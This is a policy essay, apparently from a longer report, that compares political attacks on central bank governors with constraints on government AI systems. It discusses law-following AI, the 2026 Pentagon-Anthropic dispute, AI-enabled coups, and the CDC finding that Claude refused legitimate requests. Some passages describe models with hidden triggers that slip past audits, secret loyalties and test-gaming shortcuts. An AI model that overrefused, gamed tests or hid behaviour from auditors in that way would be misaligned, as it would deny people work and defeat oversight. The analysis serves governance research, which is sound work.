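| Poland, since 2023 | A special court, after a vote in the lower house; a disputed ruling requires 276 of 460 votes | No | A council on rates; the governor and a management board on other matters | Yes, if the government obeys them | The EU court | Treating him as suspended; waiting |

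### Strict wording did little by itself

Nigeria and India had opposite rules on dismissing a central bank governor. A Nigerian president needed the support of 73 senators, while the Indian government could dismiss the governor without giving a reason. Yet Lamido Sanusi in Nigeria and Urjit Patel in India both lost their posts before their terms ended, after disputes involving public money. Nigeria's president suspended Sanusi, which the law had not ruled out, so the Senate requirement did not keep him at work. India's government made Patel's job harder until he resigned.

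Turkey's law also had narrow grounds for dismissal, but they offered little protection because Erdoğan could easily avoid the clause by using decrees. The wording of the clause does not show this.

### Decrees and courts

Presidents Erdoğan, Cristina Fernández in Argentina, Goodluck Jonathan in Nigeria and Donald Trump each tried to push out a central banker despite a law that limited removal. Their cases differ in whether the president could change the rules alone and whether a court kept the official at work during the dispute, and these two features seem to matter together.

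Of the four officials, only Lisa Cook of the US Federal Reserve remained in office. She was also the only one with both protections: Trump could not rewrite the Federal Reserve's law, and judges ordered the Fed to let her keep working. In Turkey, Erdoğan could change the rules alone, and no court kept a governor in office. In Argentina, Fernández could also rewrite the rules by decree. A judge reinstated Martín Redrado within a day, but he was out again two weeks later, and within two months Fernández had taken the reserves under new decrees. In Nigeria, Jonathan could not change the two-thirds rule by decree, but no court stepped in before Sanusi's term ran out.

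So neither a fast court in Argentina nor a law the president could not change in Nigeria was enough. Four countries are too few to prove that having both explains the result. The United States also has a richer economy, a longer tradition of central bank independence and a stronger separation of powers than the other three, so Keefer and Stasavage would have expected fewer removals there anyway.

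Comparing cases within the United States removes most of those differences. In 2025 Trump also removed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. Both sued, and lower courts ordered the government to let them keep working, but the Supreme Court suspended those orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court thought that letting a removed officer keep using executive power could do more harm than keeping a wrongfully removed one out of work, and it wanted to avoid repeated removals and reinstatements. In Cook's case, the Court accepted that risk because otherwise a president could interfere with the Fed simply by acting first.

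All three women had statutory protection and sued the same president, but only Cook kept working. The comparison is imperfect because the justices expected the government to win the other two cases on constitutional grounds and saw the Fed as different. Their view of each agency's legal status therefore affected both whether the protection was valid and who held the job while they decided.

The comparison with Latvia also shows how much the speed of a court's ruling matters. Latvia's anti-corruption office and Nigeria's president both suspended a governor based on accusations. The EU's Court of Justice put Ilmārs Rimšēvičs back in office, but its ruling took a year. A Nigerian court declined to hear Sanusi's case. He had just over three months left in his term, so even a court willing to reinstate him would have ruled too late if it had taken as long.

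Delay benefits someone in each dispute, usually whoever holds the post when the dispute begins or soon after. Cook voted on interest rates while judges considered her case, but someone else ran Nigeria's central bank while they considered Sanusi's. Delay also hurt Redrado, because Argentina's rule on emergency decrees kept his dismissal in force while the congressional committee that reviews such decrees was deadlocked.

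### Boards, terms and outside enforcers

Hungary and Latvia were subject to the same European rule on removing governors. The rule kept Hungary's governor, András Simor, in office, but the rate-setting council outvoted him once Viktor Orbán's party had filled four of its seven seats. A euro-area council of more than twenty members set Latvia's interest rate. Other countries had appointed most of them, so Latvia's government could not have packed the council even if it had wanted lower rates. An outside court can keep a governor in office, but that may not protect the bank's policy if the government also chooses most of the people who vote on it.

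Brazil and Hungary both had central bank boards, and both leaders could wait for seats to open. In Hungary, four seats opened at once in March 2011, less than a year after the election and just after parliament had gained the power to fill all four. Brazil staggered its board members' terms, so Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva did not have a majority of his own appointees until January 2025, two years into his term. That delay left time for inflation and a weak currency to give even the governor he had appointed reasons to raise rates.

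Dividing a decision among several people helps mainly when the leader has to fight separately to remove each of them. A board offers much less protection if the leader can dismiss its members at any time, as in Turkey, where Erdoğan replaced governors, deputy governors and an outside member of the committee. Brazil's law protected the whole board. The Fed's governors are also protected individually, which is why Trump had to fight over a single seat.

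A fixed term has a similar weakness, since it protects an official only until it ends. Orbán appointed György Matolcsy after Simor served his full term, and Lula appointed Gabriel Galípolo after Roberto Campos Neto served his. Both replacements were legal. Matolcsy cut rates for years and Galípolo raised them, but economic conditions differed too, so we can learn little from the comparison about which appointment rules produce independent successors.

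### Cases that do not fit

Poland doesn't fit this explanation well. Under its preferred reading of the law, Donald Tusk's coalition has enough votes to suspend Adam Glapiński, the central bank governor, but he has kept his job. A government less concerned about its reputation might already have suspended him.

Legal rules alone don't explain Turkey after 2023. Fatih Karahan has been governor since February 2024, whereas Ağbal lasted four months under much the same rules. A better explanation is that Erdoğan now wants, or at least tolerates, high rates. The Constitutional Court's 2024 ruling, which Business Recorder reported might bring more stability, explains less because parliament did not restore the governor's old protection. In the terms of the worked example, Erdoğan now gains less from an override, while the legal obstacles to one have hardly changed.

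Restoring the governor's protection by statute would have helped only partly. A leader needs legislators' votes to change a statute, but that is little obstacle to one who already controls those votes, as Orbán did.

Jerome Powell's case does not fit the pattern neatly either. The for-cause clause may have discouraged Trump from dismissing him, but it could not stop prosecutors from investigating him. A judge and a senator, Thom Tillis, did more to end that investigation. Tillis was retiring and happened to hold the deciding vote on a committee, circumstances the Fed's designers could not have counted on.

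### Blocking, delaying and exposing a removal

Few features in these cases blocked a removal outright. The combination that came closest was a rule that the leader could not change alone, a court that returned the official to work, and a government that obeyed the court. Latvia had this combination under the treaty, though it worked slowly. The United States has it for now, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could drop the for-cause clause or say that no hearing is required. Trump can also remove Cook if a court ultimately decides that the allegations against her are sufficient cause.

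Notice, hearings and advisory committees are weaker protections. They make a leader wait and explain, but the leader may still go ahead. Before dismissing Redrado, Fernández had to consult a committee, separate from the one that deadlocked. It could only give advice, and it backed her. Trump can satisfy most of the Supreme Court's procedural demands by giving Cook another chance to respond. Fixed and staggered terms also delay a leader, and no one has to bring a case.

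Delaying a leader can work as well as blocking them if they run out of time, as Trump may in trying to remove Cook. Delay was less useful against Fernández, who needed the money during 2010 and got it by 1 March.

Other rules mostly make an attack visible. A public dismissal with stated reasons lets other people judge the leader's action and punish it. Lohmann calls this punishment an audience cost, and the audience may be voters, investors, firms and unions that negotiate wages, or other politicians. She argues that these groups notice different things. Most voters can see that a president has fired a central banker, but few follow who nominates the outside members of a rate-setting council. Specialists do, but they are too few to decide an election.

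Leaders therefore have a reason to choose the least visible method that works. Orbán's party changed a rule on appointments, and India's ministry opened a consultation. Making dismissal harder may even push leaders towards such methods, the seesaw effect that Ioannidou and colleagues described.

Lohmann's example of a well-guarded institution is Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, which set the country's interest rates before the euro. Regional state governments appointed most members of its council and also controlled the second chamber of parliament, which had to agree to changes in the bank's law. The central government changed the bank's structure in 1957 and again in 1992, after German reunification, but only after delays and political fights.

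Most German voters ignored both disputes. The regional governments paid little attention to inflation, but they resisted because they wanted to keep their right to appoint council members. This gave them a reason to protect the bank whatever they thought of its policies. Lohmann warns that a country which copies the Bundesbank's formal rules does not also acquire such defenders. Nigeria's law gave senators a vote on removing the governor, but they confirmed Sanusi's successor without ever having voted on Sanusi's removal.

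## Which features carry over to constraints on AI systems

The protections in the central bank cases depended on officials who refused what a leader wanted and on other people who kept those officials in office. Governments now use AI systems for official work, and some researchers want to build those systems to refuse unlawful orders too. This constraint would require a government's system to follow the law and legitimate procedure even when the officeholder in charge wants something else.

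### Systems that would refuse an unlawful order

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents be designed to obey the law. They consider agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert. A law-following AI is loyal to the person it works for but refuses to break the law, while an "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that helps its principal and the risk of getting caught is low. A henchman would still obey most laws most of the time, so a government could not tell from a clean record which kind of agent it had.

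O'Keefe and colleagues think the distinction matters most in government, because officials often have legal immunity and the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain them. They therefore want a check that requires anyone who wants to use an agent in a high-stakes post to show first that it follows the law. The agent would have legal duties but need not have any rights. They give priority to constitutional law, criminal law and basic rules on injury to others rather than demanding perfect obedience to every rule, and they leave open how an agent should act when the law is unclear. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that the check should cover agents whose users tell them to break the law.

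*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI systems could do work that even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants to do, and those people sometimes refuse. In Argentina, Cristina Fernández needed police officers to stop Martín Redrado at the central bank's door and a deputy willing to replace him. A leader whose AI systems did such work would have fewer people to persuade. The paper recommends that developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share advanced systems with several parties. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

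Other researchers doubt that anyone can build or verify a law-following system. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that a trained model is not ordinary software, so engineers cannot simply write in a rule that makes unlawful conduct impossible. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), AI systems often find shortcuts that pass a test without serving its purpose, so it is hard to tell whether a system that passes is really committed to the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the separate problem that an act may be legal because it is harmless when a person does it, yet cause harm when AI systems do it much faster or on a much larger scale.

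OpenAI and Anthropic already publish rules for their models, which they wrote themselves and can rewrite. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to what people intend. Models should follow that intent within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and under human oversight. Anthropic published a constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, but should not resist legitimate attempts to correct or retrain it.

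### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were in a dispute over the government's wish to drop Anthropic's limits on the use of its model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used its model.

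In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

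Hegseth made the government's main argument, which was that authority over military operations belonged to the commander-in-chief and that Anthropic's "unelected tech executives" wanted "veto power" over them. Emil Michael, one of his deputies, raised a practical objection, saying that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. Michael also inferred that the company might disable or alter its model during a battle, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president.

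Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

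Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had not first given it a chance to respond, and had misused a law aimed at covert sabotage. She doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" in an email on 4 March, a day after the formal designation.

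Hegseth had also relied on a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which only a federal appeals court in Washington could review. On 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Gregory Katsas, who had sided with Trump in Lisa Cook's case, wrote the opinion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the reasoning:

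- The 2018 law covers the risk that anyone may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive.
- Anthropic may have no remote switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber".
- The Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term and not for its views.
- Late notice did no harm, because Anthropic had since responded and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

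Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", which suggested to her that the word covers deception, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings can coexist, because the 2018 law has the broader definition. But under the majority's reading, almost any supplier that insists on an unwelcome restriction could qualify, because many software suppliers can change what their products do in the next version. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the uncertainty this creates for contractors.

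Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought the court would probably rehear it, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

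Even a complete court victory for Anthropic would not restore the two limits. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its supplier, and her March injunction did not require it to use Claude. Judges kept Cook voting at the Federal Reserve, but they could only stop the government from punishing Anthropic.

The dispute also didn't quite test law-following AI, because a system that refused only unlawful orders would have met Hegseth's demand for "all lawful uses". Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses that might be legal, which is the gap that *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* describes.

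### Tenure and legal rank

The comparisons from here on are inferences from the central bank cases, not findings by O'Keefe, Davidson or the courts.

A fixed term has no direct counterpart for AI models. A governor stays until the term ends, but a developer can retrain a model and a customer can replace it. Leading developers release new models several times a year, a higher turnover rate than that of Turkey's central bank governors after 2019. A government could promise to keep one version for five years, but that version would soon be out of date. It makes more sense to protect the rule, so that each new version must pass the same test as the last.

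How long such a rule lasts depends on its legal rank.

| Where the rule sits | Who can change it | Closest central bank parallel |
|---|---|---|
| A model's training | The developer, with a new version | A governor's own convictions |
| The developer's policy | The developer, at any time | Custom, as in India |
| A contract | Both parties, or the buyer by not renewing it | A short term that the government need not renew |
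| A directive or decree | The minister or president alone | Turkey's decrees of 2018 |
| A statute | The legislature | The Federal Reserve's for-cause clause |
| A treaty | All the countries that joined it | The European rule that protected Latvia's governor |

Anthropic's two limits were in its usage policy and contracts. In January 2026, Hegseth required "any lawful use" language in all the Pentagon's AI contracts with only a memorandum. A statute prohibiting the same two uses would have put him in a much weaker position, because he could not have called it a private company's ideology and would have needed Congress to change it.

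Training ranks low as a legal constraint, but it affects what a system does more directly than higher-ranking constraints do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A contract alone would not have blocked those requests. The episode also shows that refusals built into a model can obstruct legitimate work that the developer did not foresee.

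### Choosing a supplier

Choosing an AI supplier is like appointing a central bank governor, and it may be the easiest way to get around a constraint on AI. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. No law required Hegseth to justify his choice of vendor or ask the Senate to confirm it.

Davidson and colleagues' advice to buy from several suppliers could therefore help or hurt. Suppose three suppliers each independently have an 80% chance of refusing an abusive order. A leader with only one supplier has a 20% chance that it will comply. A leader who can pick any of the three has a 49% chance that at least one will comply (1 − 0.8³). But if all three must approve the order, the chance falls to 0.8% (0.2³). Having several suppliers protects the public only when a leader needs more than one to agree. In practice their decisions would not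 be independent, because a leader who threatens one supplier also warns the others.

A supplier has some influence if its product is better than the alternatives. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon allowed up to six months to remove it. By mid-April, White House officials were discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, with the company, and two federal agencies were reportedly using it. The government loses more by overriding the restrictions of a supplier with a better product, but only until a competitor catches up.

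### Notice, approval and courts

Notice and hearing carry over fairly well. A law could require a ministry to log every change to a system's rules, notify an outside body and wait a month before the change takes effect. The logs would be easy to keep, and the delay would matter most before an election or during a crisis. The weakness is that a leader who can declare an emergency can often avoid the delay. In Cook's case the Supreme Court required notice before a removal, but the appeals court let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections later because the Pentagon said it had to act quickly.

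The law could also imitate a staggered board by requiring a ministry, the supplier and an auditor whom parliament appoints to approve any change, with terms that end in different years. As in Hungary, control would go to whoever chose most of the approvers. A board changes gradually as members leave, but a ministry can replace every copy of a model on the same day, so the law would also have to require gradual replacement, for instance one agency at a time.

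Court protection carries over badly. Redrado and Cook could sue to keep their jobs, but a model has no standing in court, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not propose giving it any, so somebody else must sue. Anthropic did so within a week of its designation, because the government had damaged its business and reputation. A supplier that quietly agreed to a change would have no reason to sue, and citizens might never hear about it. A legislature could give an auditor the right to sue when a ministry weakens a system's rules, much as the European Central Bank could sue over the removal of Latvia's governor.

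A right to sue protects less if the change takes effect during the case. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges described the company's possible losses as "relatively contained" and did not want to manage military purchasing during a war. That is a reasonable way to weigh a company's money against military needs, but it leaves out the public's interest in the two limits, which nobody in the case had a legal right to defend.

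### Changes that nobody can see

The lira plunged when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed the central bank governor, Naci Ağbal, because investors knew who had been removed and could guess what his successor would do. A ministry that modifies an AI system gives them no such signal. The system may keep its name, answer ordinary questions as before and behave differently only when it receives a particular order.

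Tests can reveal some changes. Suppose a modified system gives an unlawful answer in one out of every 1,000 test situations. An auditor who runs 300 tests has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one such answer, and one who runs 3,000 has a 95% chance. But these figures assume the bad answers are scattered at random. If the system misbehaves only in a situation the auditor never thought to test, even a million tests may not reveal the problem.

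Markets might not react even to a public change. A ministry's AI system does not set the interest rate on anyone's savings, so few investors would have money at stake. Experts, other suppliers and the developers' own staff are more likely to react. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former judges and retired military officers. They could do so because Hegseth and Trump had announced the dispute on social media. A leader who wanted less opposition would have let the contract lapse without announcing it.

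### A minister and a system that refuses

Suppose a country's budget law divides school funding among provinces by number of pupils, and the finance ministry uses an AI system to send the money. Two months before an election, the minister orders the system to withhold payments from provinces the opposition governs. It refuses and records the order. The minister now has four options.

The first is replacement, in which the minister switches the system off and tells officials to make the payments by hand. The officials may also refuse, and they can talk to journalists. Replacement works only if enough loyal staff remain to do the job. A ministry that has cut most of those posts cannot easily manage without the system, so automation would make this move harder.

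Retraining the system attracts less attention. The minister asks the supplier for a version that leaves legal questions to the ministry's lawyers. The request sounds reasonable, and sometimes is, because AI systems can misread the law. If only the supplier's own policy prevents the change, a few executives who want to keep a large customer will decide in private. But if a statute requires an independent auditor to test each new version and publish the results a month before use, the minister has to explain the change during the election campaign.

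A new decree is the hardest case for a law-following system. Suppose the minister persuades the president to cite an emergency and suspend the funding formula by decree. A system that treats every decree as law will withhold the money. If it judges the decree for itself, it would be deciding which laws are valid, a power that Fernández's supporters said Redrado did not have. A legislature could settle this in advance by requiring the system to keep paying under the old formula for a fixed number of days while a court decides whether to suspend the decree. Without such a rule, a law-following system gives little protection against a leader who can rewrite the law alone.

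Finally, the minister can switch to a rival supplier whose system does what the ministry tells it. This works if the ministry tests its own purchases, but not if every supplier must pass the same independent test.

The minister needs only one of these options to work. A law that made retraining difficult but didn't restrict purchasing would mostly lead the minister to switch suppliers, which is another case of the seesaw effect.

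### Whether an AI constraint could outlast a governor

Constraints on AI may be more durable. Leaders have pressured central bank governors through their pay, their reputations and the threat of prosecution. None of this works on a model, which has no family, career or savings and does not resign for personal reasons. A leader also cannot look for the most pliable official in a department if the whole department uses systems with the same training. And a system becomes harder to remove as a government comes to rely on it. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and a state that ran its taxes, pensions and courts on one model might need years.

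Constraints on AI systems may be weaker than those protecting central banks, because a model may be less able to expose political pressure. When leaders attacked central bankers, some spoke out, as Lamido Sanusi and Viral Acharya did, and others went to court, which made it harder for leaders to act quietly. A model can refuse and leave a record, but a ministry may control who reads it.

The system's developer also intends it to accept correction. This is sensible, because nobody could fix the mistakes of a system that resisted every attempt to change it. But it means that a law-following system cannot defend its own place in government. People have to do that, and the people best placed to do it work for a company that wants contracts. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, a risk few companies would accept to keep two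 clauses in a contract.

Constraints on AI also have less custom to protect them. The Federal Reserve had a century of custom behind it when Trump tried to fire Cook. Rules for AI systems are only a few years old, so a leader who ignores them does not break with tradition.

The second case is stronger on present evidence. The advantages in the first case depend on governments being unable to replace an AI system quickly, and the United States had several suppliers to choose from. This could change if legislatures passed the kind of statute that O'Keefe and colleagues want, with outside tests that apply to every supplier. No country in the central bank cases kept a protection for long merely because an official was stubborn, and there is little reason to expect an AI system's refusal to comply to be more effective.

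### Rules that nobody voted for

Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives deserves an answer. Central bank governors are also unelected, but a legislature gave them their powers and can take them back. Nobody voted for Anthropic's limits or OpenAI's Model Spec. If a few companies supply most of an elected government's AI, their rules could limit what that government can do, and voters could not remove the people who wrote them.

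O'Keefe and colleagues consider the law a more legitimate standard for AI than a developer's values, because a system that follows statutes enforces rules that elected legislators made and that a minister has no democratic mandate to break. This is a good reply for the part of the problem that law covers, but it doesn't extend to Anthropic's two limits, which went beyond existing law.

The company defended those limits by saying that it was declining to sell something and that the Pentagon remained free to buy elsewhere. That defence is fair when other suppliers exist, but it weakens as the number of capable suppliers falls, because a refusal by all of them would in effect be a law. The government's position has a similar problem, because "all lawful uses" leaves the executive's own lawyers to decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the courts may not review their opinion for years. Congress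 could resolve both problems by deciding which military and surveillance uses of AI to allow.

The government's lawyers also raised a narrower concern that critics of Hegseth should take seriously, which was that Anthropic could secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into a future model. They offered no evidence that it had done so, and Lin found none. Still, no government should have to run a system with rules that only the supplier knows. The remedy is an independent audit of what each model will and won't do, which Davidson and colleagues also recommend for finding secret loyalties. A defence ministry could use the audit to check whether a supplier had added its own rules, and parliament could use it to check whether the ministry had removed any.
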